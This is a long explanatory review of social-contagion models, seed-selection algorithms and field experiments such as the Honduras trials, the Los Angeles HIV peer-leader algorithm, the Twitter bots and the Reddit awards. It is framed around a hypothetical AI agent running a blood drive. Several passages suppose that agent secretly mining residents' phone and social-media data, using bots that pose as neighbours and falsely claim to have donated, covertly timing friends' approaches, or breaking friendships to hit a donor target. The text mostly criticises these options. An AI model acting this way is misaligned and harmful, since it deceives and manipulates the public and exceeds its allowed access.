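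Finding the best set of seeds is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The greedy algorithm is a simple alternative. It starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the person who would raise the expected spread the most, until it has chosen k seeds. With diminishing returns, each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible spread, because adding all k members of the best set would close the whole gap, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it alone. With 200 seeds, the final gap is at most (1 − 1/200)²⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the best spread. The greedy choice therefore achieves at least 63% of the best spread, minus a small error from estimating spread by simulation. If the best 200 seeds would produce 300 new donors on average, the greedy choice would produce at least about 190.

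In tests on large networks of scientific collaborators, the greedy algorithm did significantly better than choosing the people with the most ties or the most central positions. But the guarantee and the tests cover only spread within the model. An agent with the wrong map of the town, or the wrong probabilities, has no such guarantee with real donors.

Fixed thresholds above 1 can break diminishing returns. On the ring with a threshold of 2, the first seed adds only herself as an adopter, but a second seed next to her adds 99. The threshold here is half of each person's contacts. Kempe and colleagues show that, assuming P ≠ NP (a widely believed conjecture in computer science), no fast algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of the best spread in every network with fixed thresholds like this one.

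The greedy algorithm succeeds on this particular ring because the jump in adoption appears when it chooses its second seed. But if everyone has ties to three people on each side and a threshold of 3, any two seeds reach nobody but themselves, so the algorithm scores adjacent seeds no higher than distant ones. If it puts the first two on opposite sides, a third seed brings the total to only three adopters, whereas three seeds in a row would have reached all 100 people. An AI agent that learned by trial and error could make the same mistake. Its early trials would suggest that seeding doesn't work, until it happened to seed three neighbors of the same person.

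### Why friends of random people have more ties

Most organizations have no map of a town's social ties, but they can find well-connected people cheaply by picking residents at random, asking each to name a friend, and approaching the friends. This method, called friendship-nomination targeting, relies on the friendship paradox, the observation that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do.

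If Rosa is friends with four people who don't know each other, the five of them have 1.6 ties on average. Suppose an organizer picks one of the five at random and asks for a friend's name. Four times out of five the answer is Rosa, who has four ties. Otherwise the organizer has picked Rosa, and she names someone with one tie. The named friend has 3.4 ties on average, because well-connected people can be named by more people.

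This holds in general, provided everyone has at least one friend. Suppose each person names one friend at random, and add up the expected number of ties those named friends have. Take any two friends, one with *a* ties and the other with *b*. The first names the second with probability 1/*a*, which contributes *b*/*a* to the total, and the reverse contributes *a*/*b*. The sum *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* is at least 2, and equals 2 only when *a* = *b*. Adding this up over all friendships gives at least twice the number of friendships, which is also the total of everyone's own ties. So named friends have, on average, at least as many ties as people in general, and strictly more unless every pair of friends has the same number of ties. On the ring, where everyone has four ties, asking people to name friends gains nothing.

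People with many ties can be poor seeds, however. In *The Influence "Paradox"*, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) simulated networks of 100 people with an average of seven ties each, in which a person adopted once 15% of their contacts had. They seeded the ten people with the most ties. Everybody adopted in a random network, but only slightly more than half did in a network where ties were concentrated on a few hubs. They suggest that a hub's contacts have few ties to each other, so they can't reinforce one another once the hub has adopted. Hubs that aren't seeds are also harder to convert when the threshold is a share of contacts, because a hub with 40 contacts needs six of them to adopt first. Their reanalysis of a village trial in Honduras found a similar pattern for water chlorination, though it included only nine villages with hub seeds.

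### When choosing seeds well is worth little

For simple contagions, choosing the best seeds may not help much. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) show that, in the independent-cascade model on a broad range of random networks, either a few additional random seeds can spread the behavior further than the best possible seeds, or even the best possible seeds don't spread it far.

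Live ties make this fairly intuitive. If they connect 30% of the town into one large group, any seed in that group reaches all of it, and the chance that ten random seeds all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. If the live ties form only small groups, even the best seeds reach just one group each. A detailed map of the town doesn't help much in either case.

The result assumes that people adopt after a single contact and that the organizer can wait. With a threshold of 1, a single random seed on the ring eventually reaches everybody, but it takes 25 rounds, so a blood service that needed donors by Friday might still care about placement. With a threshold of 2, random choice does much worse, because two random seeds land within four places of each other only 8% of the time. Five random seeds have about a 60% chance of including such a pair, and ten have over 99%. Matching two well-placed seeds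 therefore takes about ten random ones, which is more than "just a few".

Sadler (2025), in *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, proposes a method between choosing seeds at random and mapping the whole network. The organizer sorts people into coarse categories and fits a random network model to them, then calculates how many new adopters an average seed in each category would generate and seeds the category with the highest number. For a blood service, the categories might be nurses, students and retirees. The method needs far less detailed data than the usual methods, and less computing power.

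These results weaken the case for version B of the blood drive, in which the agent secretly searches phone and social-media data for influential residents. If donating is a simple contagion, the service could probably do as well by approaching a few more people at random or by concentrating on nurses, so it would be hard to defend the search as necessary. The defense is stronger if donating is a complex contagion.

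### Experiments on reinforcement

Centola tested the ring's prediction in 2010 with an online health community he built. He gave each of 1,528 volunteers a set of anonymous "health buddies" and randomly assigned them either to a clustered network, where a person's buddies were often buddies with each other, or to a network with random ties. Everyone in a given pair of networks had the same number of buddies, and participants got a message when a buddy joined a health forum. About 54% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38% in the random ones, and it spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks.

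Centola's experiment supports the idea that reinforcement helps, but counts against strict thresholds. Each network started with a single seed, so if everyone had needed two adopting buddies, nobody else would have joined. Lee, Lazer and Riedl add in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (2025) that Centola randomized the shape of the network but not how many adopting buddies each person had, and that his artificial network excluded existing relationships.

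Lee and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with a coupon for mobile data, in a phone network of 48 million people. They randomly arranged for people to have one or two friends whom the company had encouraged to share the coupon. They estimate that one adopting friend raised a person's chance of using a coupon within a week by about 1 percentage point, and two raised it by about 6 points. If the two friends had acted independently, the increase would have been about 2 points. Reinforcement was stronger among people with many friends in common. The estimates assume that the encouragement worked only by getting the friends to adopt, which might not be quite right because a friend could recommend a coupon without using it. Still, this is probably the best evidence that complex contagion exists outside the laboratory.

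In 2018, Centola and three colleagues studied how a committed minority can overturn an established convention. In ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, members played in pairs, trying to agree on a name for a pictured face, and earned money when their answers matched. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters joined in and always used a different one. The group switched to the new name when confederates made up about 25% or more of its members, but smaller minorities failed to change it.

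That number doesn't carry over to blood donation, because players lost money by disagreeing with their partners, whereas a resident can give blood even if nobody else does. If a similar threshold did apply to donating, 200 seeds would be just 2% of the town, far too few to tip it all at once. But ten seeds would be a quarter of a 40-member choir, so an agent would do better to seed the town one small group at a time.

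### Telling influence from similarity

By contrast, a large migration between social media platforms seems to have spread mostly through simple contagion. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, followed 276,431 academics on Twitter (now X), 18% of whom opened accounts on Bluesky. They attribute 63.6% of these moves to simple contagion, 31.8% to outside shocks such as the 2024 US election, and only 3.6% to complex contagion. The theory of complex contagion would have predicted otherwise, because leaving behind an audience built up over years looks like a sacrifice. Their explanation is that people could open a Bluesky account and see how it went while keeping their Twitter account.

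The main difficulty in studying how behavior spreads is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Two friends who both give blood may have influenced each other, or they may have met at the hospital where they both work. Either way, donors cluster in the network.

Quelle and colleagues test in two ways whether academics moved from Twitter to Bluesky because their contacts did. The first uses a court order that suspended Twitter in Brazil in August 2024, which pushed many Brazilian academics to Bluesky for a reason unrelated to the preferences of their contacts abroad. Academics outside Brazil who followed several Brazilians then became more likely to move as well. The second compares each person whose contact had just moved with a very similar person whose contacts hadn't. A contact's move roughly doubled a person's own chance of moving the next day, and the effect faded within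 a week.

Comparisons that ignored similarity overestimated peer influence about tenfold. Similarity explained 62% of the apparent effect for people with one contact who had recently adopted, and up to 93% for people with three or more. This matters to the dispute over complex contagion, because if similarity inflates the effect most for people with many adopting friends, researchers who don't correct for it can mistake a simple contagion for a complex one.

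The 3.6% figure has a weakness too, because it depends on how well simulations resemble people. Quelle and colleagues trained a program on simulated migrations, which didn't include homophily, and had it label each real move. Even so, the program labeled about 10% of moves by the people least invested in Twitter as complex, meaning that they needed reinforcement, against 1% for the most invested.

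The overall growth curve can't settle the question either. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that a behavior with reinforcement between friends can spread through a population at almost the same pace as one without it. While adopters are rare, hardly anyone has two adopting friends, so reinforcement seldom has an effect.

Both sides could be right about the behavior they studied. The evidence on blood donation is thin. A first donation takes an hour and involves a needle, which suggests a higher threshold, but a donor can stop after one try, just as someone can stop using a second social media account. The Zurich phone calls raised the chance that the other person at the same address would donate, so one contact can be enough for people who live together and have given blood before. Someone who has never donated might well need more than one contact.

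### What an optimizer gains by surrounding people

If thresholds are high, an agent trying to maximize the number of donors benefits from surrounding a resident with several adopters, but how much depends on how reliably the seeds themselves adopt. The coupon experiment estimated that one adopting friend raises a person's chance of adopting by 1 percentage point, and two raise it by 6. If only 10% of seeds adopt, two seeds who share a friend will both adopt just 1% of the time. On average, they raise that friend's chance of adopting by 0.24 points, only slightly more than the total of 0.20 points they would add if aimed at two different people. Shared friends were also rare in the experiment, where only 2.2% of the people with a tie to a seed had ties to both seeds in a pair. Lee and colleagues conclude that clustered seeding is unlikely to beat random seeding under these conditions.

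If both seeds were certain to adopt, the comparison would be 6 points against 2. An AI agent could get closer to that certainty than an ordinary campaign can, because it can track individuals. It could recruit one of a woman's friends, wait until he had donated, recruit a second, and then have them both speak to her. Both friends would be real donors, but she might not realize that anyone had arranged the timing.

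In Version D of the blood drive, bots that pose as neighbors can claim to have donated at any time, and the agent can place five of them in the same online group on the same evening. This is easier than persuading real neighbors, so an agent that only counted donors would have good reason to prefer it. The agent could discover this tactic without a theory of complex contagion, just by noticing that residents donated more often after hearing from several accounts.

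## Field experiments that seeded behavior through people

The models lead to conflicting recommendations for where a blood service should place its 200 seeds, and trials in real communities are the best way to choose between them. Such trials are rare because a researcher needs dozens of separate communities and usually has to find out who knows whom in each. The review *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) lists only three works that tested seeding through friends on real people rather than in simulations.

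### Vitamins and chlorine in 32 villages

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, worked with 5,773 people in 32 villages in the mountains of Honduras. They mapped each village's network by asking residents to pick out their spouses, siblings and friends from photographs. Then they introduced two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying drinking water, to 5% of the people in a village. These seeds were random villagers, the villagers whom others had named most often, or the named friends of random villagers. They used each method in nine villages per product.

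Every seed received the product, instructions for using it and four tickets to give to people outside the household. Those people could take a ticket to a local shop, pay a nominal fee for the same product, and get four more tickets to pass on. Each ticket was identifiable, so the researchers could follow a product from person to person without relying on anyone's memory.

| Share of tickets redeemed | Random villagers | Most-named villagers | Friends of random villagers |
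|---|---|---|---|
| Multivitamins | 66.2% | 61.0% | 74.3% |
| Chlorine | 55.6% | 55.9% | 54.5% |

For vitamins, the ticket redemption rate was 8 percentage points higher in villages seeded through named friends than in those seeded through random villagers, a relative increase of 12%. People redeemed 951 tickets in the friend-seeded villages, about 104 more than they would have at the random villages' rate. For chlorine, the choice of seeds made no detectable difference.

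Kim and colleagues suggest that vitamins spread as a simple contagion because they are easy to take and villagers already thought well of them. People used chlorine for laundry, so putting it in drinking water meant changing a habit. This fits the theory of complex contagion, but the two products differed in other ways too. Chlorine was cheap and easy to find, while vitamins were harder to get, so a vitamin ticket was worth more.

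The vitamin result also looks less solid beyond the seeds' own contacts. The percentages above treat each ticket as independent evidence, although there were only nine villages per method. In a model that allowed for differences between villages, first-round tickets were still redeemed about 1.65 times as fast with the named friends as seeds (95% interval 1.10 to 2.47). The named friends had no clear advantage in the second round, when ticket holders passed tickets on to others.

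The most popular villagers did worst with vitamins, which is surprising because on average 2.2 times as many people had named them as had named a random seed. Kim and colleagues guess that popular people tend to befriend each other, so these seeds kept reaching the same part of the village. Hsiao and Christakis reanalyzed the same data and found that how much popular people befriended each other hardly predicted chlorine redemption. But popular seeds did spread less chlorine where a few people held most of the ties. For vitamins, that relationship was flat or slightly positive, mainly because of one village.

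This matches their theory that a hub's contacts can't reinforce one another, provided that chlorine had the higher adoption threshold. Their main evidence for the higher threshold is that fewer people took chlorine, which could have other causes. Although the data cover more than 1,200 individuals, everyone in a village shares the same network, so the comparison rests on nine villages. Even so, a blood service probably shouldn't start by recruiting the most popular people in town.

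### Health visits in 176 villages

Nine years later, *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reported a much larger trial in another part of Honduras, with 24,702 people in 176 villages. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months and taught them about pregnancy, newborn care, diarrhea and related subjects. The researchers varied the share of households that got visits (0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100%) and chose the households either at random or by picking a friend of someone in a random household. Two years after the first survey, they measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among all participants, visited or not.

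The visits had a significant direct effect on 33 of the 117 outcomes, and 18 showed a significant spillover to households without visits. (A chart in the paper shows 49 spillover outcomes, apparently based on a different criterion.) Some of the spillover reached friends of friends. The program could make a large difference to what people knew. In villages where health workers visited everybody, 50.7% of people knew that babies should have only breast milk for six months, compared with 29.5% in villages without visits.

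The most striking claim is that a campaign might do as well by reaching a third of households as by reaching all of them. In villages where health workers visited 32% of households, chosen through friends, 98.4% of people agreed that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child, compared with 98.7% in villages where they visited every household. But there isn't much room for improvement when nearly everyone agrees. Airoldi and Christakis report that partial coverage came close to full coverage for 113 of the 117 outcomes, but 84 of the 117 showed no direct effect on the visited households, so making fewer visits would be expected to make little difference to those outcomes.

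Choosing households through friends had a small advantage. It was clearly more efficient for 34 outcomes, where it reached the same result with 7.4 percentage points fewer households on average, or about four fewer in an average village of 57 participating households. That average leaves out the outcomes where friends did no better, so it overstates the method's overall advantage. When Airoldi and Christakis counted only households that had received at least 15 visits, choosing through friends did better on 93 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.9 points. For the effect on households that got no visits, the saving across 113 outcomes was 1.5 points, or less than one household per village. The benefit was greater when the program covered few households, and asking someone to name a friend is easy, so the method may still be worth using.

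Airoldi and Christakis also conclude that knowledge spreads more easily than practice. Their comparison of the two seeding methods supports this only weakly, because choosing seeds through friends was more efficient for 20 of 68 knowledge outcomes and 13 of 44 practices, about 30% of each. The difference is clearer in the effect of coverage. Practices gained more than knowledge as the share of visited households rose, as we would expect if people need several examples before they change what they do. In a blood drive, then, news of a shortage would probably spread further from a few seeds than donating would.

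### Students, gossips and farmers

Seeds can also work by changing what a community regards as normal. In *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow reported a trial in 56 American middle schools with 24,191 students. In half the schools, they invited a randomly chosen group of 20 to 32 students to take a public stand against conflict. The students ran their own campaigns, putting up posters and giving wristbands to classmates they saw behaving well. Over the year, these schools recorded about 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than the others.

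The effect was stronger where the lottery happened to pick more of the students who get the most attention from their peers. This seems to contradict the Honduras experiment, in which seeding through popular villagers worked poorly. The results may differ because students can see what a popular classmate does without being friends with her, whereas villagers had to hand vitamin tickets to one another.

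In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and Jackson used a simpler method, asking Indian villagers who would be good at spreading news. In 213 villages in the state of Karnataka, seeds learned of a chance to win a phone or cash by making a free call. Villages averaged about eight calls when the seeds were chosen at random and about twelve when their neighbors had nominated them. Respected elders did no better than random villagers. In 521 villages in Haryana, seeds received news of monthly vaccination camps, and about 22% more children got vaccinated each month where the seeds were nominees than where they were chosen at random. Their method is close to version A of the blood drive, in which the agent asks residents whom others listen to.

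*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay, Magruder and Mobarak, 2021) describes an experiment in 200 villages in Malawi. In each village, two farmers learned pit planting, a way of growing maize in holes that hold water. In some villages the local agricultural adviser picked the two farmers. In others the researchers picked them by running a model of simple or complex contagion on the village's network. Pit planting often failed to spread at all where the adviser chose. It was more likely to spread from farmers chosen with the complex-contagion model. The researchers conclude that many farmers need to learn from more than one person before they try the method, so two trained farmers are most useful when they know the same people.

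### An algorithm that chose peer leaders

In the closest precedent for an AI that picks seeds, computer scientists and social workers in Los Angeles used algorithms to choose peer leaders for HIV prevention among homeless young people. The young people were clients of drop-in centers, which offer food, clothing and other help. The peer leaders were seeds who received training about HIV and then talked to friends about condoms and regular testing. The usual way to choose peer leaders is to recruit the most popular people at the center.

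*Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) describes a first pilot with 62 participants and no comparison group. The researchers used a Facebook app and their own observations to work out which participants were friends. Among those who completed every survey, the share with a recent HIV test rose from 58% to 82% after a month, while condom use didn't change.

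Later pilots compared ways of choosing the leaders. *Algorithmic Social Intervention* (2018) describes four pilots, each with 60 to 70 participants and a different method. A month later, 70% to 80% of the other participants had heard about HIV prevention from a peer in the study if an algorithm had chosen the leaders, compared with 27% if the leaders were the most popular participants. *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019) covers three pilots with 173 participants and adds that centers had begun to switch to the algorithms. That seems hasty, because each method was tested on only one group, and the groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to the method. The percentages also measure only whether participants heard about HIV prevention, which is much easier than acting on it.

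Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth*, then tested an algorithm called CHANGE on a larger scale. CHANGE doesn't need a full map of the network. Staff interview roughly a fifth of the participants about their contacts. They pick half of these interviewees at random and the other half from the friends of the first half.

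The algorithm then does influence maximization with the independent-cascade model. Nobody knew the probability p that information would cross a tie at these centers, so CHANGE looks for leaders who would do fairly well at any value. Let f(S, p) be the expected number of people that a set of leaders S reaches, and OPT(p) the most that any set of that size could reach. The aim is to make the following as large as possible:

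the minimum, over all p, of f(S, p) / OPT(p).

Suppose one set of leaders would achieve 95% of the best possible reach if news travels badly and 60% if it travels well, while another would achieve 80% and 75%. CHANGE selects the second set because its worst case is 75% rather than 60%. (Strictly, it optimizes a random mixture of sets, because finding the best single set is computationally too hard.) It also assumes that only half of the people it picks will turn up for training, since some won't have the bus fare and others may be in jail. Staff therefore train about four leaders at a time, and the algorithm picks the next few based on who came.

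The trial enrolled 713 young people at three centers. Each center tried three conditions: leaders chosen by CHANGE, the most popular people as leaders, and no leaders. These were at least six months apart, so most clients had moved on in between. *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention* (Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020), written by the social workers on the project, reports that 20% of participants became leaders, while Wilder and colleagues put it at about 15%. The leaders had four hours of training and seven weeks of check-ins.

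The only behavior with a statistically significant difference was anal sex without a condom, which carries a high risk of passing on HIV. The table gives the share of participants who reported having it in the previous month.

| | At the start | After 1 month | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders chosen by CHANGE | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Most popular people as leaders | 34% | 35% | 24% |
| No leaders | 22% | 21% | 24% |

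After adjusting for differences between the groups, Wilder and colleagues estimate that CHANGE lowered the odds of this behavior by 31% compared with no leaders (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.49 to 0.98). They estimate a 20% reduction for popular leaders, which was not statistically significant (0.80, 0.55 to 1.17). They conclude that CHANGE was substantially more effective than the usual method.

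This doesn't follow. Both estimates are comparisons with having no leaders, and one of them just reaches statistical significance. The relevant comparison is between CHANGE and popular leaders, and a rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that chance could easily explain the difference. The changes did appear sooner with CHANGE, which would be useful at centers where most clients leave within six months.

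The design weakens the result further. The study had only nine groups of young people, three for each condition, and did not assign individuals at random. People in the same group also influence each other, so 713 participants provide less evidence than 713 strangers would. All the behavior is self-reported, and 42% of participants missed the three-month survey.

HIV testing, one of the two things the leaders promoted, rose in all three conditions with no clear difference between them. At centers without leaders, the share of people with a recent test rose from 72% to 81% in a month. Rice and colleagues suggest that being asked about HIV tests in a survey may prompt people to get one. If so, the survey, rather than the peer leaders, may have caused much of the rise in the 2016 pilot.

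CHANGE did much less than the blood service's agent would. Social workers invited the leaders, trained them and decided what they should promote. The algorithm adjusted to who turned up, but not to whose behavior changed. Wilder and colleagues explain that methods that learn from results may need tens or hundreds of rounds, and a single round of this program took months. An agent that posts in a town's online groups could complete that many rounds quickly, so the trial is a better guide to how such an agent might choose seeds than to what else it might do.

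### How much the choice of seeds can achieve

It's easy to confuse the effect of a seeding program with the effect of choosing its seeds well. The 30% drop in school conflict is relative to schools that had no program, and the researchers picked the seeds by lottery. Trials that compared ways of choosing seeds found smaller gains: 12% more vitamin tickets, no gain for chlorine, 22% more vaccinated children and a few household visits saved. Wilder and colleagues also cite a 2018 analysis by Chin, Eckles and Ugander, who used improved statistical methods and concluded that choosing seeds by nomination does not measurably help.

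Suppose, as in the earlier estimate from Zurich, that 200 seeds would bring the town 32 extra donors, counting the seeds themselves. If better seeds raised that number by 12% to 22%, the blood service would gain four to seven more donors. An agent with a target of 400 would therefore gain little from choosing its seeds more carefully.

The trials also give some support to version A over version B's secret search of phone and social-media data. Asking villagers a simple question worked well in India. In Honduras, the researchers had to map entire villages to find the most popular people, who turned out to be the least effective at spreading vitamins. The Los Angeles team planned to use Facebook but dropped it because some young people didn't use it and many others weren't Facebook friends with the people they spent time with. Phone records might be a better guide, but none of these trials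 tested them.

### What seeds, recipients and bystanders knew

All participants in the two Honduran trials gave informed consent. In the vitamin and chlorine trial, the seeds knew they were supposed to hand out tickets and explain the product, but they didn't know how the researchers had selected them. This is a normal precaution in research, because a woman who hears that she is unusually popular might try harder, and then nobody could tell whether her position in the network or her pride made the difference. A blood service that isn't running an experiment doesn't have this reason to withhold how it selected people.

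The Los Angeles team was more open. Staff told participants that a computer program would use the names of their contacts to choose peer leaders. Wilder and colleagues noticed that young people were much more willing to name their contacts when staff explained this. They didn't test this in an experiment, but it counts against the idea that a campaign has to hide its methods to work. Nine of the 71 people whom staff approached for the 2016 pilot refused to take part, mainly because they didn't want to hand over Facebook information. The algorithm selected 24 people as leaders, and staff reached 16 of them. Only one declined to be a leader, although just 11 took part.

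The case is less clear for the people the seeds talked to. In the vitamin trial, the tickets made it fairly obvious that a friend was passing on something from an organized program, and shopkeepers accepted tickets only from people who had joined the study. Conversations about condoms in Los Angeles had no such visible sign. A peer leader there could earn $60 for the training and $20 for each of seven check-ins, $200 in all, and a friend who didn't know this might take the advice as more spontaneous than it was. Most of these friends were probably participants who knew that the study had peer leaders, but the leaders could also talk to people who had never enrolled.

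Every trial in a real community has such bystanders. In the vitamin and chlorine trial, 886 of 6,659 eligible people declined to take part. In the larger Honduran trial, 18.8% of the people in the researchers' census stayed out of the study but still lived among the seeds. They were more likely than participants to be men. Including people who skipped the census, about a quarter of the roughly 32,800 eligible residents never joined. In Los Angeles, the researchers at least discarded the names of contacts who weren't in the study.

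According to Yale University's *Honduras Social Network RCT Cohort* (2024), the team running the larger trial held meetings to learn which health problems worried villagers, involved local health workers and indigenous leaders in the planning, and obtained verbal consent from each participant. It withheld the trial's results from the villages until the end. Its partners avoided radio, flyers and posters, because public information would have made it impossible to see what spread from person to person. Avoiding them was necessary for the experiment, but it left unvisited households dependent on their neighbors for the news, so an ordinary health campaign should use the radio.

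The visits may also have affected people's relationships. Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks*, looked at who went to whom for health advice in 110 of the 176 villages. In villages without visits, 64% of these ties lasted two years. Where health workers visited 5% to 30% of households, ties between visited and unvisited people were less likely to last. The reported odds imply that about 57% survived if the visited person had asked for advice, and about 53% if the unvisited person had.

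Papamichalis and colleagues also report that unvisited people with a direct tie to a visited person lost 54% of their advice ties, relative to people in villages without visits. This is probably an overestimate. People who knew one of the few visited people probably started with many ties, and people with unusually many ties tend to have fewer at the next count even without visits. Unvisited people with no direct tie to a visited person gained 9%, which fits this explanation. Among all unvisited people in these villages, the loss was about 5% and not statistically significant.

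The evidence from the social ties is harder to dismiss, and a donation campaign might affect ties in a similar way. If the blood service trains 200 residents and presents them as the people to ask, fewer neighbors may go to the retired nurse they used to consult.

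## Experiments that placed bots among people

A human seed may skip the training, forget the message or decide not to pass it on, whereas a bot follows its program. Researchers can therefore put a bot at a chosen point in a network, fix how it behaves and measure how the people around it respond. They began doing this well before language models could hold a conversation, using bots that followed a few simple rules.

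### Slightly random bots in a coloring game

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) had 4,000 people play an online coordination game in networks of 20. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could see only their direct neighbors' colors. A group succeeded once no two neighbors had the same color. The group's bonus shrank over time and disappeared after five minutes.

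Groups often got stuck. Two neighbors might still have the same color even though everyone had chosen the color rarest among their neighbors, so nobody could improve the result alone. Someone had to make a move that looked bad locally to free up the rest. The researchers therefore replaced three of the 20 players with bots that picked a color at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time and otherwise made the best local choice. They put the bots in the best-connected, least-connected or random positions.

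Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 puzzles, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots held the best-connected positions and acted randomly 10% of the time, groups solved 17 of 20 puzzles, and the median time fell by 56% to 103 seconds. Deadlocks between people who had no tie to a bot also became shorter.

This was the only one of nine combinations that clearly beat the groups without bots (p = 0.015), which isn't strong evidence after nine comparisons. The experiment's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, lists a shorter median time, 71 seconds, for very random bots in the least-connected positions, but six of those 20 groups never finished. The general finding that some randomness breaks deadlocks is more believable than the advantage of this exact combination.

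We can learn little about persuasion from the game, because every player already wanted the group to succeed. Persuading a resident who doesn't want to give blood is a different problem from helping willing players out of a deadlock.

### Bots that rearranged ties

Their next game added a conflict of interest. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, put 1,024 people into 64 groups of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player could cooperate by paying 5 cents per neighbor to give each neighbor 10 cents, or pay nothing and keep whatever the neighbors gave. Some players could then cut or form a tie after seeing how the other person had just behaved.

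In most groups, each person also had a tie to one bot. Bots that always cooperated didn't stop the usual decline in cooperation, and neither did bots that copied the person's last move. Other bots cooperated and also offered people extra chances to change their ties to each other, which people could turn down. The effect depended heavily on which ties the bots offered to change.

| What the bots offered | Cooperating in the first round | Cooperating in the last round |
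|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a randomly chosen tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting a tie to a non-cooperator | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Each row covers only eight groups, but the differences are large. Introducing free riders to generous people, in the hope that the free riders would reform, did no better than having no bots. It mostly gave the generous people more neighbors to pay for. A single bot with five ties also raised cooperation in a group of 16. It first offered people the chance to drop non-cooperators, then introduced them to more cooperators once they had only cooperative neighbors.

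Shirado and Christakis describe cutting ties to defectors as a form of decentralized ostracism. In the game, the excluded person loses a few cents. An agent that copied the strategy in a town would suggest that donors drop friends who don't donate, some of whom would be anemic or otherwise ineligible. Breaking ties was the method in this experiment, whereas the health visits in Honduras may have weakened some ties as a side effect. An agent given a target number of donors and no instruction about friendships would have no reason to avoid breaking them if doing so worked.

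### Twitter bots that posed as Californians

The first large test outside a laboratory game took place in late 2014. *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes 39 Twitter bots that students in Denmark built for a course on social networks. Each bot had an invented personality, with a taste in music and a favorite sports team. It claimed to live in the San Francisco Bay Area and tweeted at hours that suited California. The team regularly checked that bot-detection software classified the bots as human. The bots gained about 25,000 followers by following strangers who tended to follow back.

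The bots then promoted hashtags that nobody had used before. One encouraged people to get a flu shot and another to high-five a stranger. Not all were prosocial, since one spread a rumor that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. Students wrote the original tweets, and the bots retweeted each other, so many people saw the same hashtag from several accounts.

Mønsted and colleagues compared two models of when a follower would retweet. In the simple-contagion model, every exposure has the same chance of success, whichever account it comes from. In the complex one, only the number of different accounts κ matters, and the probability of a retweet is

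ρ_low + (ρ_high − ρ_low) / (1 + e^(−w(κ − κ₀))).

This curve stays near its lower limit ρ_low while few accounts have shared the hashtag, climbs around a threshold κ₀, and levels off at ρ_high. The number w sets how steep the climb is. The researchers couldn't know which tweets people had actually seen, so they tried a range of assumptions. The complex model fitted better under every assumption, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

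However, the Twitter experiment did not randomly assign people to follow one bot or five. Someone who follows back five strangers may also be quicker to retweet, which would look like reinforcement. The coupon experiment by Lee and colleagues randomized the number of sources, so it remains the better evidence for complex contagion. The Twitter experiment also measured retweets rather than flu shots, and it did not record many retweets. *Twitter Bots for Good* (Dawson, 2017) reports that several hashtags received more than a hundred retweets and likes.

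Emilio Ferrara, one of the researchers, told Dawson that many separate bots posting synchronized content should work better than one broadcaster with many followers, and suggested this could help in a health crisis. But if reinforcement works because people take each account for a separate source, 39 bots with one operator give them a false impression even when every tweet is true. This is version D of the blood drive, in which bots pose as neighbors, except that the Twitter bots mostly passed on other people's enthusiasm and didn't claim to have had a flu shot. Indiana University's ethics board approved the experiment.

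### Awards from an apparent human or a declared bot

Version C, where labeled bots thank donors, has a closer parallel on Reddit, a discussion site where users can buy each other awards that appear as a badge below a post. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) selected 2,442 recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 popular forums. They randomly assigned these to nine conditions, with 263 to 275 in each.

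The treatment groups received an award worth $1 and a short message from an account that either looked human ("Hi, Reddit stranger") or identified itself as a bot ("I'm a bot, beep boop"). The control group received neither. Each message gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's clear logic, empathy, or moral integrity, or that the post had won a lottery. Oda and colleagues expected bots to have more influence when they cited logic or a lottery, and humans to have more when they praised empathy or morals.

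None of the eight kinds of award made people more active over the next 12 hours. Activity dropped in every group, including the control group, because the researchers had picked people in the middle of a burst of posting. It dropped further among those who got a lottery award from the bot, who made fewer contributions than the control group (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). Among the minority who wrote enough to analyze, tone also became less positive (p = 0.037).

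Many people did reply privately to the messages, usually with a friendly thank-you, and they were significantly more likely to reply if the account looked human. They replied to the human-looking account less often when the reason it gave was a lottery than when it was praise for logic (p = 0.003) or morals (p = 0.038).

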